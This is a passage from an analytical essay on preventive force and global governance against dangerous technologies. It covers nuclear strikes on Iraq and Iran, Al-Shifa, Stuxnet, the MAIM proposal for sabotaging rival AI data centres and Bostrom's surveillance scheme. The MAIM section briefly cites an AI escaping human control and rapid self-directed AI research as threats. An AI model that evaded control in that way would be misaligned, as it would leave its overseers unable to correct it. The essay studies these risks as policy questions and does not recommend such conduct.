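The rebels whom the Caroline supplied were non-state actors, and the United States had not sent them. Modern attacks by non-state groups based in other countries have led to the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state attacked by such a group may strike it in another country without that country's consent if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The United States relied on the doctrine in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria.

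In 2016 the lawyers Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten states that had expressly endorsed the doctrine. Others, including Brazil and Mexico, have objected to or questioned it, partly because the attacking state judges for itself whether the other government has done enough. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In 2004 it described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state, but in 2005 it left open whether large attacks by irregular forces could also justify it.

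The doctrine is also hard to reconcile with due diligence. A poor state that has met that duty may still be "unable", so foreign aircraft could bomb its territory even though it did nothing wrong.

### A laboratory that might make a pathogen

Suppose intelligence officers in state A learn that six people in a rented laboratory in state B have ordered DNA from a dangerous virus. They may be planning an attack or developing a vaccine. What A may do depends on what else it knows:

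| Evidence | What A may do |
|---|---|
| Suspicious orders but no sign of a planned attack | Share intelligence and ask B to inspect; force would be unlawful |
| A planned attack, and B's police are ready to act | Help B's police raid the laboratory; force without consent would be unnecessary |
| Release expected within days, and B refuses to act or cannot | Use force on the American and British view; many other states would disagree |
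| The group has released the virus and is making more | Claim self-defence with a much stronger case, though some would still demand B's consent |

Waiting for B's answer can be dangerous if its officials might warn the suspects. The United States sent troops to kill Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 without telling the Pakistani government, because US officials feared a leak. Bombing the site might kill the neighbours, scatter the virus, or destroy evidence of where the group had sent samples. A ground raid could secure the samples there, but it would expose the troops to infection and might start a fight with B's army.

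A's legal case for force is strongest when the virus is almost ready. By then, the group may have moved some of it elsewhere. An earlier strike would be more likely to work but harder to justify.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

The same conflict appears in the record of strikes on nuclear programmes. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime raids caused a modest delay, while wartime raids caused less because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

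Fuhrmann's history of the cases shows how much the results varied:

| Target | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | The first raid failed; later bombing cost Germany a few months' production, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1980 | Iran | Minor damage |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Reactor destroyed |
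| Bushehr power plant, Iran, from 1984 | Iraq | Varying damage to an unfinished plant |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States | Heavy damage to some; other sites escaped, partly because planners did not know of them |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Reactor heavily damaged |

Strikes worked best against programmes that depended on one known facility. They could also frighten off suppliers. France, which had built Iraq's Osirak reactor, refused to help the country's nuclear programme after the 1981 raid (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that a strike on Iran would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild.

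These findings rest on little evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel and each on a single reactor. Israel may have chosen those targets because they were easy to destroy, so the strikes' success is weak evidence about harder targets. Nobody can observe how fast the programmes would have advanced without the raids.

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that strikes have done the most to delay a nuclear bomb when the attacker acted well before the threat was imminent, which is also when its case under international law is weakest.

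Legal objections may not deter an attacker. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation kept states from attacking. Governments were more likely to attack when they thought a rival with the bomb might use it or behave more aggressively. But in Fuhrmann's case history, India's leaders called off a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush decided against a US strike on al-Kibar because he expected a severe backlash.

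### Did the Osirak raid stop an Iraqi bomb?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs. Defenders of the raid add that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this account in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), using Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists. She found that before 1981 Iraq's nuclear work had drifted towards a weapons option without firm political backing or a proper organisation. Osirak was also poorly suited to secret plutonium production, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have monitored it. After the raid, Saddam committed to a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff.

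However, the raid also forced Iraq to take a slower route to a bomb. Without a reactor to make plutonium, its scientists had to learn to enrich uranium, mostly with a cumbersome electromagnetic method. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, they had still not enriched enough for a bomb. The war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Both sides can therefore be partly right, depending on the period considered. Suppose that without a raid, a ruler has a 20% chance of ordering a bomb, which would take four years to build. A raid raises that chance to 70% but lengthens the work to ten years. The raid then cuts the chance of a bomb within five years from 20% to zero, but raises the chance within fifteen years from 20% to 70%, unless something else stops the programme first. In Iraq the Gulf War stopped it, but nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait.

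### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States joined on 22 June. Imagery analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the damage in CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*:

- **Fordow.** American aircraft dropped 12 of their heaviest penetrating bombs on this enrichment plant inside a mountain. There were only six craters, which suggests that two bombs hit each point. They seem to have been aimed at ventilation shafts.
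- **Natanz.** Israel hit the power supply and support buildings of Iran's largest enrichment site, and the United States dropped two penetrating bombs on the underground halls.
- **Isfahan.** The two countries hit more than two dozen buildings at a complex that converted uranium into the gas used in centrifuges and could also turn it back into metal.

An Israeli ambassador said the strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists. CSIS thinks their loss could slow Iran considerably, because running centrifuges takes practical skill that people cannot learn from manuals. Neither country hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site under construction about two kilometres from Natanz.

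President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but other assessments differed:

| Source | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Leaked preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Limited effect, with "low confidence" |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | Programme set back by one to two years |
| CSIS, summer 2025 | Major damage, but some underground sites and the uranium may have survived |
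| US intelligence estimate after the strikes, unchanged in May 2026 | Time to build a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

The last estimate, from sources quoted in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), implies a delay of three to nine months. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because some concern damage to buildings and others concern how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Iran could lose all its known enrichment plants and still need only months to build one if it kept its uranium and had a small hidden plant.

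The legal case for the strikes was weak. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, which argued that Iran threatened its existence. But American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. A breach of safeguards is not an armed attack, and the board's finding did not authorise force. Even Bethlehem's looser test requires evidence that somebody is planning to attack.

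### The war from February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American aircraft mostly attacked conventional forces, political leaders and arms factories, while Israel hit several nuclear targets.

The IAEA tracked the damage from outside, using commercial satellite images. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the entrance buildings at Natanz were damaged and a heavy water plant at Khondab was severely damaged. At Bushehr, Iran's operating nuclear power station, an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. A direct hit on an operating reactor could spread radiation across the Gulf. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power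 stations because of this kind of danger, but Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified it.

A truce on 7 April did not last. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By 21 July American forces had bombed Iran on ten consecutive nights, according to *US Intelligence Assessment Says the US Cannot Bomb Iran Into Capitulation* (DeCamp, 2026). DeCamp, who writes for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, cites a Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies expected the bombing to have little effect on Iran's negotiating position. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reports that new American assessments in September suggested Tehran thought it now understood the limits of American pressure. Fighting continued in November, when an American aircraft struck a missile site on Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA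 chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

### 440.9 kilograms

The most important unanswered question is what happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began, and had verified all but 8 kg. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, this uranium has already been through about 99% of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material.

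The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In February 2026 the agency had seen vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but it could not tell what they were doing.

Inspectors left Iran for their own safety by the end of June 2025, and a few days later the Iranian president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran later restored some access. PBS reported that by February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant, but not into the bombed ones. Inspections stopped again when the second war began, and in the nine months that followed, the only known visits were to Bushehr, in June and September.

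On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that an Iranian spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The original finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites and came a day before the bombing, so the attacks cannot have caused it. They are a more plausible explanation for Iran's refusal of access since then. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China can veto any measure against Iran.

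Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning. When the IAEA issued its report of 13 November, seventeen months later, it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks.

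### Time gained and knowledge lost

Supporters of the strikes can point to results. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, although more than a year has passed since American analysts estimated that it would need 9 to 12 months. This does not disprove the estimate, which assumes that Iran decides to build one.

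Critics point to the loss of monitoring since the strikes. Before the strikes, inspectors could track Iran's declared uranium from one visit to the next. After a long gap, they must find and count it all again. If they returned and found only 380 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 60.9 kg would contain about 37 kg of uranium-235, more than enough for one nuclear weapon by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors might be unable to tell whether the strikes had scattered it or Iran had hidden it.

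The strikes caused only part of the IAEA's loss of knowledge about Iran's nuclear program. Iran stopped letting inspectors into its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the IAEA had already lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Iran also chose to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, although the IAEA insists that a war does not suspend Iran's obligations. But governments that consider a strike should expect this response, because the inspectors' findings would help the attacker judge what it had missed and choose its next targets. Coe and Vaynman found that this fear was behind many refusals of arms control.

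The June 2025 strikes probably gained some time but made it much harder to know how much. The 2026 war seems to have had a worse result on nuclear grounds, since American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change and inspectors lost access they had begun to recover. The war may also have given Iran's leaders a stronger motive to build a bomb. Their next steps could take place at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Time gained by force is most useful if governments use it to reach an agreement that lets inspectors back in, which they have not yet done.

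### Al-Shifa and the risk of a false alarm

The attackers in Iran knew that their main targets were nuclear sites. The United States was less certain about its target on 20 August 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, which it suspected of making ingredients for the nerve agent VX. Two weeks earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, and President Clinton's officials believed that Osama bin Laden had links to the factory.

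The main physical evidence for the strike on Al-Shifa was a soil sample that the CIA had obtained near the factory. A laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. But a chemist hired by lawyers for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, found no trace of EMPTA in other samples. Idris had bought the factory only months before the strike, and American officials did not know who he was when they chose the target. The Treasury froze his American bank accounts, then released them in 1999 rather than defend the decision in court. Some former officials still stand by the strike, but no public evidence has shown that Al-Shifa made chemical weapons.

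The missiles killed one person at the site and destroyed a factory that produced a large share of Sudan's medicines. Germany's ambassador at the time later guessed that the shortage had killed tens of thousands of people, though nobody counted the deaths.

A single positive test is weak evidence when weapons factories are rare. Suppose that 1 in 200 suspicious factories makes weapons, and that a test detects 95% of these but also gives a false alarm at 5% of innocent ones. After one positive result, the chance that a factory makes weapons is only about 9%. A second, independent positive result would raise it to about 64%, so a strike would still have more than a one-in-three chance of hitting an ordinary factory. The problem is worse for biological laboratories, because much of their equipment and many of their microbes have legitimate uses.

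### Sabotage by software

A government can also damage a facility without bombing it. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, interfered with the centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Stuxnet had disabled about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of how long it delayed the programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. In a 2013 article, Ivanka Barzashka argued that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

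Stuxnet had a considerable advantage over bombing because it killed nobody and did not start a war. It also gave Iran no obvious reason to expel inspectors. But it spread to around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, and its discovery let other governments and criminals study how it worked. Most legal experts who have examined it consider it a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment, but they disagree about whether it was grave enough to count as an armed attack.

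### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers expect sabotage to keep the peace between AI powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states would not let a rival finish building superintelligent AI, because the rival could use it to dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Those states could spy on the project, corrupt the AI's training, hack the power supply and, if that failed, attack the data centre with missiles. Data centres are large and easy to damage. Each state should therefore expect rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and decide not to make one. Hendrycks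 and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the relationship between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to avoid false alarms.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the logic is closer to Osirak. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss. MAIM threatens an attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on a judgement about what it will produce. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to disaster for the attacker, *L* the resulting loss, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *E* the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage pays when:

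*s* × *p* × *L* > *E*

If *L* is 1,000, *E* is 50 and sabotage works half the time (*s* = 50%), a government should attack once *p* passes 10%. If the rival spreads its training across many hardened sites and *s* falls to 10%, the threshold for *p* rises to 50%. Deterrence therefore weakens as states protect their data centres, as Iran protected Fordow by building it inside a mountain.

Critics first question whether rivals could estimate *p*. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and an important new algorithm might not show up in satellite pictures. A government will act too late if it sees too little, and it may attack a harmless project if it sees alarming but ambiguous signs.

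Even with good information, states need to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the threshold has to come early, before a project becomes too advanced to stop. But an early threshold would cover much ordinary commercial research, and governments might not believe that a rival would risk war to stop it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also warned about escalation. However the attacker described it, a missile strike on a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

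Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms in an essay later in 2025. They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information, because large AI projects employ many people, leak constantly and have weak security. They proposed watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems rapidly carry out AI research by themselves. They also argued that states can start with deniable or reversible sabotage instead of missiles, and that the alternatives, an unrestrained race or one state's monopoly, would be more dangerous.

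The reply on information is persuasive for the largest projects, but less so if better algorithms reduce the computing power they need. The answer on thresholds is incomplete, because AI may take over research gradually and nobody has agreed how much automation is too much. Escalation remains the most serious difficulty. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Under MAIM, nuclear powers would have to make similar threats against each other, and stay calm when an unexplained failure in a data centre might be sabotage.

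MAIM also stops working once a developer has trained a model, because the developer can copy the weights to other places in hours. Destroying the original data centre would then be like bombing Iran's enrichment plants after the uranium had been moved.

### A file, a skill or one person

Force still has a role against small groups that need a place to work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces invaded Afghanistan and ended an al-Qaeda project to develop anthrax there. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the project was further along than intelligence agencies had believed. The Taliban had given al-Qaeda a safe haven, so local police would not have raided its laboratory.

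A file is much harder to attack. In autumn 2020 US Cyber Command and Microsoft separately disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, but its operators set up new servers and were active again within weeks. Because TrickBot depended on servers, it could at least be disrupted repeatedly. A model or genetic sequence saved on a disconnected laptop has no servers to disrupt, and destroying that copy would achieve nothing if thousands of other people had the file.

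Killing a skilled person can slow a state programme that relies on a few experts, but it does less where the skill is common. If 10,000 people can make a dangerous pathogen, killing one reduces the number by 0.01%. If AI systems supply part of the expertise, new people can also acquire the ability faster than any government could find them.

The remaining case is an individual who already intends to attack. In August 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. His death removed one of the group's most capable recruiters and hackers. The United States could kill him this way because he was in a war zone beyond the reach of any friendly police force. If he had stayed in Birmingham, his home city, human rights law would have allowed the police to kill him only to protect someone from an immediate threat. But they could have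 arrested him, searched his computers and found out who else had the files.

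## Would stronger world institutions close the gaps?

No friendly police force could have arrested Junaid Hussain in Raqqa. Some writers think the most dangerous technologies call for an authority that can act everywhere.

### Bostrom's two missing capacities

Bostrom argues this as part of the vulnerable world hypothesis. He thinks a vulnerable world would need two capacities that it now lacks: preventive policing that could stop even people no punishment would deter, and global governance that could make states cooperate when they have strong reasons to cheat or stay out.

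Bostrom reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives as general solutions. Censorship only delays the danger, because someone else can rediscover a dangerous idea. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, and the threat of prison does little to deter people who are willing to die. Ćirković proposes reducing the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom thinks that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few attackers would be enough.

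Suppose that one person in a million would attack, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose also that the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one upwards, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting 8,000 attackers to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures, so the risk falls by:

log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(8,000) ≈ 8%

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the strictest policing might involve. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He suggests that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years,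 officers would have to check about 2.2 million false alarms a day.

Policing at this level would need global governance behind it, since a single country that refused to join could shelter an attacker. Bostrom compares even a well-run country that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. An effective world institution could compel such a country to join. Policing alone would also do nothing about a weapon that rewards the state that strikes first. Bostrom thinks such policing could even make wars worse, because states that control their people closely are better at raising taxes and armies.

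He argues that the hypothesis is a reason to build each capacity, and that the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he does not judge whether the world should build either. He admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life, and make people afraid to speak freely. A world government could become a "single point of failure", because a regime that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative.

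Bostrom also warns against waiting for proof, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but concedes that this could still make oppression more likely.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international body control of nuclear technology. State Department advisers, led by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspections alone would fail. A government could build nuclear plants for peaceful purposes, let inspectors in, and later seize the plants to make bombs.

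The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and license safer work such as medical research. Any national enrichment plant would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was meant for weapons. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would know that its rivals could do the same.

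Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that violators must face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would get rid of its own bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto.

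On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, which never came. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and inspectors, stop its own bomb project, and trust an Authority in which America's friends would probably have had a majority, while the United States kept its bombs. Truman told Baruch not to give up the American weapons until it was certain that nobody else could arm. A different timetable might have removed some of these objections, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably wanted the bomb whatever terms were offered. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

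The closest equivalent for AI is a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The narrow supply chain for chips would help, but the task looks harder than Baruch's in two respects. No country had a civilian nuclear industry to give up in 1946, whereas the leading AI developers are now among the world's most valuable companies. AI models can also be copied, unlike uranium, and people all over the world have already downloaded capable ones.

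### The call for an AI institution

Governments have asked for much less. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement at the UN. The text appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They made three requests:

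- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

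The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated the third request in a statement the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But the Call is cautiously worded and not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds. An institution that can only convene states could hold a meeting when a model becomes dangerous, but it could not enter a data centre or stop a training run.

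The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call at its launch, and The Tribune reports that India, Japan and South Korea did not either. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, so an institution without those two countries would have little to inspect. The signatories do have one chokepoint, because the chip-equipment maker ASML is based in the Netherlands, but the Call does not propose using it.

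Some of the absentees have since joined related talks. France organised a remote meeting on 9 November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September Call and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *International security of the AI* (2026), from the Lebanese news site Libnanews, reports that the British and Japanese prime ministers took part, as did seven companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister said states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Shared testing seems easier for these governments to accept than a new inspectorate.

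### The unofficial American and Chinese proposals

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* contains a separate set of proposals, giving one American and one Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Straits Times' headline, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, can make the proposals sound like a plan for an AI version of the IAEA. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote the paper. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

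Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. The "safeguards" in the headline are rules of conduct and a means of communication. The article mentions no agency, inspectors or penalties, so each government would judge for itself whether the other had followed the rules. It also says neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

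### What the IAEA can do

The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, is what governments settled for after the Baruch Plan failed. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 as a body that would hold some nuclear material and spread peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and it began work in 1957. Only a trace of Baruch's idea of international ownership survives, in the reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA has owned in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere.

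The IAEA's right to inspect comes from agreements that each country signs. If its 35-member board finds a breach, the board can demand that the country correct it, cut off technical help and report the country to the Security Council. No board member has a veto, so Russia and China could not stop the report on Iran in September 2026. But only the Council can impose binding sanctions. After the board reported Iran in February 2006, the Council imposed sanctions within a year. When the board reported Syria in 2011 over the reactor that Israel had bombed at al-Kibar, Russia and China objected and the Council took no action.

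Funding is another weakness. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year for everything from safeguards to cancer treatment. The United States owes about a quarter of that, so a late US payment can disrupt the agency's work. An AI agency would have the same problem and would also have to compete for engineers with the companies it inspected.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could set up an AI body, as it did in 2025 with a scientific panel on AI. It could not give that body power over states. A treaty could give a body such power, but only over the states that joined. Removing the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members over AI sanctions would require amending the UN Charter, and all five would have to ratify the amendment.

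| Body or proposal | What it could do | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (1946) | Run dangerous plants and license other work | Nobody could veto punishment in Baruch's version |
| IAEA | Inspect under agreements and report breaches | The inspected state can refuse entry, and five states can veto sanctions |
| Institution in the September Call | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Not yet decided |
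| Sisson and Jiang's measures | Set rules and open a line between two governments | Either government |
| Bostrom's global governance | Compel every state to control the technology | Nobody, or it would not be reliable |

The proposals that great powers could block are the only ones they have shown any sign of accepting.

### Tyranny, error and exemption

The most serious objection to a world authority is that nobody outside it could correct it. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet and Chinese leaders lost faith in their systems partly because they could see richer, freer countries abroad. People could also leave, as thousands of East Germans did through Hungary in 1989. The leaders of a world tyranny would have no better-run country to compare theirs with, and their subjects would have nowhere to flee. With the surveillance Bostrom describes,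 the leaders could also find dissidents before they organised.

This risk has to be weighed against the benefit. Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but add a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. It would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than 1.6 times as bad as the devastation. It is far from obvious that the tyranny would be below that threshold, because Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which civilisation could recover.

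A single authority can also do great harm by mistake. West Germany and Britain allowed the sale of the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, an official at its drug regulator, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. One world regulator might have approved it everywhere. Mistaken refusals would be harder to notice, because no other country would be using what the regulator had refused. A vaccine laboratory uses many of the same tools as a weapons laboratory, so excessive caution about those tools would cause deaths too. Poorer countries also worry that rules will freeze the present gap in capabilities. The Tribune reports that India has consistently made this argument.

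Great powers would probably exempt themselves, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Security Council. An authority that could search a laboratory in Nairobi but not one in Nevada or Wuhan would be unfair and would miss many of the most dangerous projects. Bostrom's argument allows for an even more unequal arrangement, in which one dominant superpower imposes a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He notes that this would in theory be enough as far as his hypothesis is concerned.

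One reply is to keep the mandate narrow. Bostrom's case supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not the power to control trade or speech. But even a narrow law can be enforced with equipment that has much broader uses. A camera around someone's neck records political meetings as well as bomb-making, and a later government could change the law. A narrow mandate is more believable if the equipment also has limited uses. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

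Dividing control is another safeguard. Suppose five independent bodies vote on each order to shut down a project, and some number of them must approve it. Each body approves a justified order 80% of the time and an abusive one 20% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Justified orders that pass | Abusive orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

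Requiring all five bodies to approve an order almost eliminates abuse but blocks two-thirds of justified orders, a problem the Security Council shares. Requiring three or four approvals gives a better balance, though the figures hold only if the bodies decide independently. Allies usually vote together, and a government able to corrupt one body might corrupt three.

### Defence and resilience

Governments can also try to make attacks less harmful, which requires much less agreement. A country that stockpiles masks, repairs its software or develops vaccines protects its own people even if its neighbours do not. In a 2024 paper on societal adaptation to advanced AI, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that such measures become more important as AI gets cheaper, because limits on who can build or use a capability eventually stop working.

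These measures are also much cheaper than Bostrom's surveillance system, which would cost about $1.1 trillion a year at the price he gives. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparing for pandemics. Better preparation would help against natural outbreaks even if nobody ever released an engineered pathogen. Early warning needs the most cooperation, since the first cases may appear abroad. WHO rules require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the WHO cannot punish governments that fail to report.

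In 2020 Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus was sequenced, and several governments now aim to do the same in 100 days. If 100 people are infected and cases double every week, about 2 million people will have caught the disease after 100 days. If masks, ventilation and testing slow the doubling to every two weeks, the number is about 14,000. Simple measures can therefore keep an outbreak small enough for a fast vaccine to matter.

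In software, more powerful tools could eventually favour the defender. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers can then use only the flaws that the defenders missed:

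| Share that each side finds | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
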